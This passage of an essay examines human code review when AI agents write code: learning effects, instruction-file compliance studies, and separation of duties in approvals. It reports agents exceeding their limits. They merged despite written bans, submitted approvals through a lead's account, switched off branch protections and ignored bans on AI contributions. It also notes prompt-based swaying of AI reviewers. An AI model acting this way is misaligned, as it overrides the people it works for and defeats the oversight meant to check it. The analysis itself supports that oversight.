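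In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who asked for explanations didn't show better understanding. The six who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64%, about the same as the 25 who copied requirements into their prompts (65%), though some students did both. One such request was "First, explain the whole project", and an explanation given at the start can't cover code the agent hasn't written yet.

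Studies of learning in general are similarly mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to an assistant raised students' scores on a later test taken without AI, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The overview *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains were largest for people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mostly for people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

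A team that delegates its coding therefore won't necessarily lose its skills. But developers who delegate without trying to understand the result probably learn less. This matters for review because they will later have to judge code they couldn't have written or debugged themselves.

### Does anyone need a mental model?

All these experiments tested what people knew without full AI help, but at work Ana can ask an agent about the code whenever she needs to. The team behind Claude Code relies on this. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says that review should build a shared understanding of the codebase as well as find faults. But the team also wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, so many changes will have no second human reader. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports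 the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of how the codebase fits together. The team argues that nobody needs one, because the AI model can explain any part on request.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* says that software development has never required one person to understand an entire system. An agent can also read the current code, whereas a colleague may remember how invoices worked two years ago, and may be on holiday when something breaks. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, too many for anyone to learn the code by reading them all.

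Each part of the code may still need someone who knows it, even though nobody needs to know all of it. Teams have coped with partial knowledge because different people knew different parts. Whether explanations can replace that shared knowledge depends on what prompts someone to ask for them.

A failure shows the team what to ask about. If a customer complains about paying for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, Ana can ask an agent why the invoice includes the charge. The agent can trace the calculation to the second copy of the rule, even if she didn't know that copy existed. Its explanation can substitute for most of what Ben remembers, but by then the customer has already received the wrong invoice.

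Before the merge, nothing had gone wrong yet, and Ana had no reason to ask about the invoice. Ben thought of it because he remembered it. Ana could still ask a standard question about every change, such as what else in the shop uses or repeats this rule. That takes no knowledge of invoices, and the team can write the question into its review instructions once. This weakens the objection that you have to know something already in order to ask about it, at least for facts that a search of the code can reveal.

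The case for human review is much stronger when the facts aren't in the code. An agent can explain that delivery is free from 50 euros, but it can't tell whether the shop promised its customers "from 50" or "above 50" unless someone wrote that down. Practitioners quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complain that agent-written code often comes without a reason for its design, because no person decided on the design. A model asked for the reason can only reconstruct a plausible one. A standard question also wouldn't have revealed the team's plan to replace the order system, unless Ana had already suspected there was one.

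Someone also has to judge whether the explanation is correct, because a model can get the details right and still draw the wrong conclusion, as some did in Reddy and colleagues' Python test. In Spatie's *Reading code with AI, not generating it*, a developer who used Claude to navigate an unfamiliar codebase recommends treating its answers as hypotheses and checking anything important against the code. Checking requires the ability to read and debug code, which Shen and Tamkin found to be weaker among people who had used AI. Explanations on request may therefore reduce the need to remember a particular codebase more than the need for general skill.

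The Claude Code team's falling revert rate is consistent with its view but doesn't prove it, because the team knows the tool unusually well and its other safeguards may explain part of the fall. A fairer test would give the same agent and the same faults to two groups of equally skilled developers, one that had reviewed the code for several months and one that had never seen it. If both groups repaired the faults equally well, explanations would be enough for that kind of work. The test should also include faults that nobody points out, because finding those requires knowing what to ask.

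## Can written rules and AI reviewers enforce a project's norms?

Ben asked Ana to move the number 50 into the settings file because of a team convention, even though her code already worked. Teams can write such conventions down for coding agents and AI reviewers, but in the largest controlled test of 2026, agents broke about a third of the rules that applied to their work, even when all the rules were in one file. Programs and server permissions enforce rules more reliably, but only rules that require no judgement.

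### Four kinds of norm

| Kind of norm | Example | What it takes to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules a program can check | SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters | Counting characters |
| Conventions that need judgement | A PyTorch reviewer objects to needless error handling | Knowing which errors can really occur |
| Limits on scope and design | A matplotlib maintainer keeps an easy task for newcomers | Knowing what the project wants, and from whom |
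| Conduct towards colleagues | A draft Bitcoin Core policy tells contributors not to let AI write their comments | Knowing who wrote a comment |

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,759 rules, including the SymPy rule, from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. About 56% concerned something a program could inspect in an agent's work. After dropping recommendations, the researchers turned 47% into automatic checks, many of which only approximate the rule. The count doesn't include unwritten norms.

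Written rules also differ from project to project. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, and Flask prohibits one. Only 1.5% of the rules that became checks had a close counterpart in any of the other projects, so an agent can't infer a project's rules from code it has seen elsewhere.

The PyTorch example comes from ezyang (2025), in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*. Language models tend to add error handling and type checks for cases the rest of the system rules out. A program can find all the checks in the code, but deciding which ones are needless requires understanding the system's guarantees.

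Buccigrossi's *An AI Agent "Helped", Got Rejected, and Retaliated* describes how the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's fix because he had reserved the issue for newcomers to the project. Better code wouldn't have changed his decision, as with other changes that projects reject as unwanted. Bitcoin Core's rule on comments, in *doc: add an AI contribution policy* (2026), is hard to enforce because readers can't tell who wrote a polite, fluent comment.

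### Readability at Google

Google introduced review largely to keep its code readable. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied the company's practice in *Modern Code Review*, using 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Zhang (2019) lists the purposes they found in *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"*, with readability first, then education, maintaining norms, gatekeeping and preventing accidents. In notes on the same study, Reid also puts norms well above finding bugs.

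The logs cover a huge number of changes but can't show motives, so the list of purposes depends on what a few dozen engineers told the researchers. The list fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding that reviewers at Microsoft commented more on improving working code than on defects.

Google certifies developers who have mastered the conventions of a programming language, and calls this qualification "readability." According to a Google engineer quoted in an NJIT lecture, at least one other person must review every change, and either the author or the reviewer must hold readability in the language. If an agent writes the code, the reviewer must therefore hold the qualification, unless the company decides that an agent can hold it.

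### Why authors take more care when a colleague will read their work

A reviewer can influence code before reading it, because the author expects it to be reviewed. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they feel answerable for the quality of their code. The engineers gave four main reasons: their own standards, professional integrity, pride in good work, and their reputation.

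The researchers then held four focus groups with 23 other developers in February 2024. In the first hour, participants reviewed prepared code in assigned roles, such as junior developer. They began to describe quality as a shared responsibility, and one said of approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point."

In the second hour, participants discussed ChatGPT 4's reviews of code that 18 of them had written. Several praised the comments, but the shared responsibility disappeared. They pointed out that nobody can hold a model accountable and that a code author has no reputation with it to gain or lose. One participant said he might not act on its suggestions unless the issue was very big. Another wanted to use it as a first filter before asking colleagues. In a later study, *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami (2025) describes accountability under AI review as individual, with engineers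 still answering to their own professional standards but no longer to their peers.

These studies recorded how people felt about accountability but didn't measure whether their code got worse. The focus groups used paid freelancers playing roles, which only weakly resembles working with the same colleagues for years. Some of the participants' distrust was specific to ChatGPT in 2024, which, unlike current AI reviewers, couldn't see the rest of the codebase. But a better model doesn't restore the author's concern for reputation, because the author still has no one to impress.

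When Ana launches an agent, her reputation is still at stake, but only if someone looks at the code and connects it with her. If an AI reviews the agent's change and nobody else reads it, she can let an ugly solution through without Ben knowing. The risk is greatest for conventions that need judgement, because automated checks wouldn't catch a violation either.

### How agents and AI reviewers receive written rules

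Agents receive a team's rules through guidance files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. When a session starts, the agent's software looks for such a file in the repository and adds its text to the model's context, alongside the user's request. Some tools, such as OpenAI's Codex, combine several layers of instructions (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). The model then writes the code, but nothing checks that code against the file.

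A review-policy file gives an AI reviewer the team's rules along with the diff, so it can comment when a change breaks one. The rules then get a second reading from a model that isn't also working on the task. But the reviewer is still a model interpreting prose, and its comments have no effect unless someone acts on them.

AI review can still save people work. Developers whom GitHub interviewed in 2025 said that running Copilot's review before opening a pull request often removed trivial objections, such as those about missing tests, and so cut the back-and-forth by roughly a third. GitHub sells Copilot, and the figure comes from the developers' own accounts.

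Rules written for human contributors usually sit in other files, which agents' software doesn't load automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects with rules about AI. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

### How well agents follow the rules

Yang, He and Zhou also tested whether agents complied once they knew the rule. In one condition, the researchers quoted the rule in the instruction file. In another, they waited until the agent had finished its work, then sent it a single message naming the rule it had broken. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

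| Rule | No help | Rule quoted | After a message naming the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Decline to contribute where AI is banned | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

The agents usually added a missing step when someone pointed it out, but they hardly ever gave up the task when a project banned agents. That isn't surprising, since obeying the ban meant disappointing the user who had asked for a fix. A project that bans agents therefore has to enforce the ban itself. Each cell had only about 30 runs, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

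The setup in the last column is the closest in these studies to an AI reviewer with a policy file. It is a best case because the message always named the right rule, whereas an actual AI reviewer will miss some violations and report others that don't exist.

Dang and colleagues tested a much wider range of rules on 500 tasks, using two agent programs and four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026. Agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when they received a link to the project's documentation, and about 34% when all the rules were in one local file.

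The file improved compliance a lot for some kinds of rules and barely at all for others. With one agent program, compliance with commit conventions rose from 63% to 90%, but compliance with language style rose only from 84% to 86%. The models had presumably learned good style in training, but not how a particular project words its commit messages. So a team will probably gain most by writing down its arbitrary habits. Compliance with rules about AI contributions, such as disclosing AI use, remained the lowest, rising from 21% to 31%.

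Results from real projects are less certain. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared commits from the AIDev dataset, made by the 2025 versions of Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, with the instruction files in force at the time. A language model wrote a small script to check each rule. Of the 2,053 testable rules, agents followed 54% in every relevant commit, 37% in none, and the rest in some.

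Two weaknesses make this split look sharper than it probably is. A quarter of the rules applied to only one commit, so their score had to be 0% or 100%. And when the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts, 29% didn't implement the rule correctly. Many of these checked for the exact file name or value that the instruction file had given as an example, so an agent could obey the rule and still fail every time. Looking only at rules with at least five relevant commits removes most of the first problem, and 86% of those rules were still at one extreme or the other. But it doesn't fix the faulty scripts, so the 37% isn't a reliable estimate of how many rules agents ignore. The 54% also includes rules that agents would have followed without an instruction file.

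Agents can also become less likely to follow a rule during a session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance declined on average as the agent wrote more code. It recommends reminding the agent of the rule during the work and checking the result afterwards.

### Do instruction files improve the work?

Instruction files do little to make agents' code more correct. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that they didn't generally raise the share of tasks agents solved, and that they raised costs by over 20%. Agents followed the instructions well, but overviews of the codebase didn't help them. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, which showed no measurable effect on correctness and ruled out a difference of more than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents mostly failed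 because they implemented a feature badly, which no fact about the repository would have prevented.

These results are poor evidence against using the files for norms, because tests don't measure whether code follows them. But teams have a better option than prose for rules a program can check. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into executable checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in prose.

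### Two bans at Whelk

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes one example of the difference, a software product called Whelk with apps for phones and computers. Its founder is the only person on the project, and 1,551 of its first 2,364 commits list an AI model as co-author. Agents also review every change.

In August 2026, Grazier wrote a rule that agents must not put comments in the code. Seven weeks later, the code had about 1,200 new comments. A second rule, that agents must never merge changes, was also just a sentence in a file at first. On 24 September an agent merged a change anyway, and four days later Grazier withdrew the agents' merge permission on the server. Between then and the article's date, 17 November, no agent merged anything.

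According to Grazier, written rules hold until an agent has a good local reason to break them, and each of the 1,200 comments was "a small, defensible exception". But the bans on merging and on adding comments differ in more than their enforcement. Merging is a single action that a server can refuse, whereas an agent decides whether to add a comment many times in every change. The merge ban had only one reported breach while it was only a written rule. We also don't know how many comments the agents would have written without the comment ban, which may have prevented thousands.

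The case is one founder's account, and Grazier advises other companies on this subject. It is convincing on the narrow point that an agent without permission to merge can't grant itself an exception. A program could reject code comments just as strictly, but the team would then have to decide how to handle a comment that explains why a strange line of code must stay.

### Settling exceptions

Suppose Ana's team turns its rule about stored results into a check that bars shared functions from keeping results for later. An agent then tries to store the table of tax rates, which changes once a year. The rule exists to prevent customers from seeing outdated orders, and storing tax rates wouldn't cause that. Ben would probably allow it.

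A check can't take the reason for a rule into account, so the team needs a way to make exceptions, such as a marker that switches the check off for one line. If agents may add the marker themselves, the rule is again as easy to ignore as a written instruction. An AI reviewer could handle exceptions that resemble earlier ones, provided someone has recorded those decisions and the reasons for them. In a new kind of case, an AI reviewer can lay out the tradeoff between risk and speed, but the team has to make the decision because it bears the consequences. At Whelk, agents can report problems, but only Grazier can decide that one is acceptable.

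### Noticing that a rule is out of date

Agents that follow rules can do harm if the rules are outdated. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex an outdated instruction file. The agents followed it in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence moved most of the agents' choices back towards the existing code.

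Outdated rules accumulate because people add rules more readily than they remove them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an analysis of 1,867 repositories in which instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetime and older instructions were less likely to be deleted. In the author's repository, which three agent tools edited daily, an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known outdated statements, and at least 93% of its findings were correct. Many of these were simple factual errors, such as a wrong file count, which are easier to verify than a convention.

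Some rules had also become unnecessary because the models had improved. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated five tasks that agents had once failed, with and without the rule or check added after each failure. Sonnet 5.5 completed four of them, and in three of those it avoided the old mistake with or without the rule or check. The evidence is weak because the test used three runs per condition in one person's repository, but a team can easily repeat the test whenever it changes models.

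An audit can show that the instruction file and the code conflict, but often not which is wrong. Suppose the instructions require prices to be in the settings file, but half of them are now in a database. The team may have changed its mind, or several agents may have broken a rule that still holds. An agent that follows the instructions will undo the team's decision in the first case, and one that follows the existing code will repeat the mistake in the second. Ben knows which it is if he took part in the decision. People overlook outdated rules too, and these studies don't compare how often people and AI do so.

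### Creating new norms

Many norms begin as a code review comment. In July 2026, a Bitcoin Core contributor proposed a rule against naming AI agents as co-authors of commits, crediting a reviewer's comment on an unrelated pull request (*doc: Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors*, 2026). Two months earlier, reviewers of the project's draft AI policy had argued over a line that made contributors "responsible" for the code they publish. One reviewer asked what "responsible" meant, and the draft's author dropped the line.

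Dang and colleagues list two other benchmarks whose makers extracted 303 and 1,787 rules from past review discussions. So software can turn old discussions into written rules, but it needs discussions to work from. When an AI reviewer comments and an agent silently complies, the exchange contains only norms that somebody had already settled.

ezyang thinks the main purpose of review within a team is for people to reach agreement. A reviewer who only wanted the needless error handling removed could send the comments straight to Claude Code. The reviewer writes to the colleague because the colleague thought the code was acceptable, and the two have to agree on what counts as too defensive. The colleague can then correct the agent without the reviewer's help. ezyang would therefore leave mechanical problems to the author and the agent, and save human review for points on which the author and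 reviewer still disagree.

A team can have these discussions without reading every change. It could ask its AI reviewer to collect cases where rules conflict or agents keep requesting the same exception. The team could then settle those cases once a week. This would work for disagreements the AI reviewer can recognise, but it would miss the ones that start when Ben reads a change that breaks no rule and realises he doesn't want the shop's code to look like that.

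## What does an approval prove when an agent can give it?

An approval on GitHub proves that an account with the right permissions accepted a particular version of the code, but not that a person decided to accept it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that at one startup in October 2026, 27% of merges into the main branch had only approvals that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these approvals just as it would have if the lead had clicked the button.

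### Why two people have to agree

Suppose Ana wants to steal from the shop. If she can change the refund code alone, she can send some refunds to her own bank account. If Ben has to approve the change, she must hide the theft from him or persuade him to join in. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to companies that handle card payments, says that separating roles catches errors and makes fraud harder, because two people would have to collude to hide it.

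Separation of duties also guards against sabotage, such as by an angry employee or someone who has stolen Ana's password. The US government's catalogue of security controls, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, describes the aim as reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion".

Ben can catch an error or a hidden theft only if he reads the code. But an intruder who has only Ana's password can't approve changes as Ben, so requiring his approval helps even if he tends not to read closely. That protection disappears if the intruder can get an agent to approve through Ben's account.

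GitHub blocks a merge into a protected branch until another account has approved the change. It also records which account approved which version, and when, so an auditor can look up a change from months ago without relying on anyone's memory. But the auditor has to assume that only the account's owner uses it.

### What the standards require

Companies use SOC 2 audit reports to show customers how they protect data. The accountants' institute AICPA sets the criteria for these reports in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of trust in how a project manages its source code. The US catalogue also has a stricter optional control in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. The table compares these rules with those for card payments.

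| Standard | What it requires | Does a person have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company authorises, tests and approves changes before they take effect | The criteria don't specify |
| SLSA, level 4 | Two "trusted persons" agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch | Yes, though authorised automation can be exempt |
| Card payments, manual review | Someone other than the author reviews the code, and management approves it | Yes |
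| Card payments, automated review | A program may review the code, but "authorized parties" must still approve the change | Not stated in the rule itself |
| US catalogue, dual authorisation | Two qualified individuals approve and carry out changes to the parts the organisation selects | Yes, two |

SOC 2 leaves companies the most room to choose how they control changes, as long as they can show an auditor that the controls work. One of its criteria calls for companies to consider segregation of duties when they give people access, but none requires a second person for each change. Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged.

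In *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a software company says it used to have an engineer sign off every pull request for this purpose, but dropped the requirement for most changes after its output nearly doubled. The company reads SOC 2 as calling for human review, or at least for "controls that prove no single person can unilaterally ship risky changes". Companies are still working out what auditors will accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a user of the compliance platform Vanta asks whether anyone has passed an audit with AI as the only approver for some changes.

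SLSA is much clearer, because it defines a trusted person as a human. The two people can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, there is no human author, so Ana and Ben would both have to review the change. SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates outside packages, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that follows Ana's instructions is hard to fit into that definition.

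The payment rules can require three people for a manual review: an author, a reviewer, and a manager who is neither. They don't set these conditions for automated review. This allowance dates from 2024 or earlier and was probably meant for code scanners, but it doesn't exclude an AI reviewer. The documented approval is a separate requirement, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* advise against letting AI give management-level approvals. The principles are guidance, so a company could depart from them without breaking the standard.

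### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyses confidential financial documents for credit funds. Its engineering team is technical lead Manji and two engineers. Clients wanted to know how the company protects their documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit and chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account, which had administrator rights. No agent had its own account. Some sessions wrote code, one ran the merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals.

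The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents, through explicit markers or by inference from the account that opened them. Until 27 September, administrators could skip the approval, and only 103 of 391 merges had both an approval from another account and a passing test for the merged version. (These counts leave out a bot that updates outside packages.) Enforcement stayed on from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main branch from then on had both. The table shows the accounts involved in those 263 merges.

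| Account that opened the pull request | Account whose approval counted | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Lead's | An engineer's | 185 |
| One engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | Lead's, with an agent submitting the approval | 71 |

The 71 merges in the last row are 27% of the total, but 91% of the 78 changes that came from the engineers' accounts. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried marks of an agent. An agent had helped write the code and an agent had submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one person approving another's work. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

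Since 28 September, the lead's account had approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent had submitted every approval. Manji discovered this by matching commands in saved agent transcripts with events on GitHub. A hand check of 15 matched approvals confirmed all 15. GitHub's records alone would not have shown that an agent submitted the approvals, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days.

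Agents may have been involved in approving some of the other 192 merges. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using review agents too.

### Why nobody can say who decided

Manji made some of the decisions personally and told an agent to submit them, and left others to an agent with instructions to look critically for problems. Both produced the same record on GitHub, and Manji kept no list of which was which. The transcripts show that an agent issued the command, but they don't show whether Manji had read the change.

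Manji may have made most of the 71 approval decisions, or very few. Separation of duties depends on who decides, and the evidence of that can't be recovered. Public repositories have a similar gap. Manji cites Chung and Hassan, who studied 29,585 agent pull requests and noted that the logs show who carried out a merge but not who decided on it.

SOC 2 doesn't require a second person, so the company hasn't necessarily failed it. No auditor has assessed the approvals yet, but one would probably treat them as the lead's own. Manji plans to disclose how they came about.

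### Where the rule didn't hold

Agents also switched enforcement off around some merges in late September and on 1 October, in most cases under a recorded emergency procedure. They could do this because the account they used for approvals could also change the approval rules. Of the 59 merges between 28 September and 2 October, 18 lacked a valid approval beforehand. Fourteen of those got one afterwards and four never did.

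Manji argues that none of these weaknesses is new, since people have long shared passwords and made exceptions for themselves. Agents ran into them far more often because they handled so many merges. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two pull requests. As at Whelk, a written ban didn't remove the permission. Of the 45 corrections the team had written down for its agents, 35 existed only as text.

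Even a genuine approval can end up attached to code that has changed since it was approved. On 14 October, an agent merged seven related pull requests into one another within 58 seconds, on working branches that the rules didn't cover. An engineer had approved all seven, but the merges changed the code in six of them, so those approvals referred to earlier versions. GitHub lists all seven merges under the lead's name. The rules worked on the main branch, where GitHub cancelled the old approval and the engineer had to approve the combined change of 1,325 lines.

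Bashi's history is weak evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. It covers one three-person team, whose lead directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe and wrote the study with Claude's help. Full enforcement lasted two weeks. But even a small study can establish that a repository can have a perfect approval record that doesn't show who gave the approvals.

### What the engineers said about their reviews

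Manji asked the two engineers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, the statement that they read and understand every changed line of agents' pull requests. They answered 3 and 4. The engineer who answered 3 has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. An approval from this engineer therefore means that a person judged the agents' findings. That is less than reading the code, but no one can establish even that much for the lead's 71 approvals.

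Both engineers said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The other gave the example of boundary values, such as an order of exactly 50 euros in Ana's shop, and found review least useful after reading only the diff, "like a model would". The first engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again after a routine update also added little, though GitHub counts that approval the same as any other.

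GitHub also doesn't enforce conditions attached to an approval. On 16 October, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer whose approval depends on a fix should request changes instead.

Two engineers answering their manager may not be entirely frank, and their experience can't show how other teams review.

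### Remedies, and who has tried them

| Remedy | What it achieves | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own accounts | The record shows when an agent acted | Not at Bashi, but another project did so in October 2026 |
| Count only approvals from named people | Agents can comment but can't satisfy the rule | Not yet at Bashi |
| Let only people change the protection settings | Agents can't suspend the rule they work under | Not yet at Bashi |
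| Record who made each decision | The team can tell a relayed decision from a delegated one | Not yet at Bashi |
| Have someone else approve the latest version | Nobody can add code after the approval and merge it | GitHub offers this, but Bashi had it off |
| Recalculate from the records whether each merge met the rule | The team finds merges that slipped past it | Once, for the study |

Three days after the study ended, agents at Bashi were still using the lead's account. Manji intends to introduce separate accounts and stricter approval rules before the audit. The team had already made a smaller fix to a merge program that had recorded four changes as passing their tests when they hadn't. The program now checks the required test on the exact version being merged.

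Giving agents separate accounts isn't enough, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The approval rule therefore has to name the people whose approvals count. Separate accounts can also create a new gap. If Ana's agent opens a pull request under its own name, Ana is no longer the author on record and may be able to approve work she ordered. The team would also have to prevent whoever launched the agent from approving its pull request.

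A log of decisions is also no better proof than the approval itself if an agent can write "Ben approved this" in it. Manji suggests that the decision should come through a channel the agent can't use, such as an account no agent can log in to. Ben would then have to click the button himself, which takes seconds, though he could still click without reading.

Some teams let only a person merge code. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes Vycari, a two-founder company whose agent picks an issue overnight, writes the code and works through comments from an AI reviewer. In the morning, a founder decides whether the change is good enough to merge. A person therefore authorises each change, but this provides separation of duties only if that person didn't also set the agent its task.

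### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub closes the launcher's gap for its own agent by not counting the approval of whoever asked Copilot for the change.

GitHub counts its AI reviewer's approvals towards the required approvals only where administrators allow it, and an organisation or enterprise can forbid this in its repositories. In September 2026, GitHub also added to every Copilot review an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count towards the requirement.

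GitHub's announcement doesn't exclude pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. If Copilot's approvals count on those too, a repository that requires one approval could count Copilot's approval but not Ana's, because she asked for the change. When Copilot automatically reviews a bot's pull request, there may be no user to charge, in which case GitHub bills the organisation.

At least these approvals appear under Copilot's name. Anyone checking the record can see that an AI gave them and decide how much to trust them, which was impossible at Bashi.

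### Can an AI be accountable for a change?

When Ben approves a change, he accepts that others may ask him to explain it later and may blame him if he was careless. The PCI Security Standards Council argues in its principles that AI systems aren't human individuals and can't accept this responsibility, so a named person should answer for what they do. The council applies the same view to the people who check compliance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to help analyse data and review documents, but leaves responsibility with the human assessor.

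If Ana asks Ben to help hide a theft, he has a reason to refuse, because he could lose his job or go to prison. An AI reviewer faces neither risk. It may still refuse, but Ana can try different wordings until it agrees, perhaps with no risk of being reported. The reviewer also reads text that Ana or her agent wrote, which could contain instructions meant to sway it. The council recommends treating an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when planning for threats.

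The argument for AI approval is that stopping Ana from acting alone requires a check she can't remove or influence, and this doesn't have to be a person. An AI reviewer whose settings and instructions she can't alter might examine every change, while Ben approves some without looking. Ben's accountability is of little use if it only lets the shop blame him after the money is gone.

A person can still be accountable when an AI gives the approval. The council accepts that AI can inform an approval decision and carry it out. For example, a person responsible for software updates might approve each one or, if the risk allows, give blanket approval in advance. Similarly, Ben could approve a rule that lets an AI reviewer accept certain changes, and be accountable for that rule.

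But answering for a rule is different from answering for a change. If a faulty change goes in under the rule six months later, Ben can explain why he trusted the reviewer with that kind of change, but perhaps not why anyone wanted this one. SLSA's top level and the US dual-authorisation rule both require two people to agree to the change itself, so answering for the rule wouldn't normally be enough. SOC 2 leaves more room for that arrangement.

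AI approval is therefore easiest to justify when the AI acts under its own name, the author can't influence it, and a named person has accepted responsibility for the rule in advance. An AI approval under Ben's name meets none of these conditions by itself, however good the review was. Manji also recommends that teams define what a person's approval means. At Bashi, one engineer's approval means checking the agents' findings and accepting the change, without necessarily reading every line. Ben can be held to a definition like that only if the team agreed on it before he approved.

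## Which changes can be merged without a human reader?

A team can most safely merge a change without a human reading it if a mistake in it would do little harm, show up quickly and be easy to undo. Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts its changes by risk in roughly this way. Its revert rate is falling, but that rate doesn't measure how many faults a human reader would have caught.

### Three positions

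Some people argue that a person should read every change. When Anthropic launched an AI review service in March 2026, a user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that having Claude review Claude's code "does not even meet minimum safety standard". This objection is mainly to self-review, and using another company's model would partly address it. Anthropic recommends in a playbook for customers that changes require approval from a code owner, someone responsible for the affected files. But that person mostly considers whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

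Others want people to read only the risky changes. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* contrasts an old rule, "Humans review everything", with a new one in which Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review where their subject expertise matters. The Claude Code team argues that asking whether a person read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

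The most radical position is the "software factory", in which people neither write nor review code. Cate (2026) explains in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that human review would be the bottleneck in such a factory, so the team validates the software through guardrails and automation, running the program and judging the evidence of its behavior. Cate notes that most teams aren't building from scratch, and compares them to self-driving cars that have to share the road with human drivers.

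The dispute is about whether a team can tell which changes are risky without reading them, and whether running the software can reveal every fault that matters. The software factory relies most heavily on running the software to find faults, because nobody will notice a requirement that is missing from both the code and the tests.

### Why reading everything can find fewer faults

According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, review used to keep up with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than seniors can read it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and that many of its customers' pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. John Wang's *Code review bottlenecks* (2026) reports that at Assembled, a software company, the median wait for a first review rose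 from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted agents. The company then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes.

Trellis (2026) reports that its team merged 55% more pull requests a month while human review comments rose by 19%. Comments per pull request fell by about 23% (1.19 ÷ 1.55 = 0.77), which could mean that reviewers read less closely or that the code had fewer problems.

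Suppose Ben has ten hours a week to review 100 changes, or six minutes for each. If the team merges 70 of them unread, he has 20 minutes for each of the other 30. Suppose he catches 30% of serious faults in six minutes and 60% in 20. Reading less then finds more faults if:

share of serious faults in the changes he reads × 0.6 > 0.3

Having the reviewer read only the 30 changes therefore works better than having him skim everything only if those changes contain more than half of the serious faults. If they contain 16 of the 20, he catches about ten instead of six. If they contain only eight, he catches about five. The detection rates are invented, but the argument for reading only risky changes always depends on how well the team can identify them.

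Sorting changes is difficult because a dangerous one can look harmless. A classifier based on size would have ranked Ana's one-line correction to the delivery rule among the safest changes of the week. Someone who wants to steal from the shop also has good reason to make a malicious change look routine.

### The Claude Code team's process

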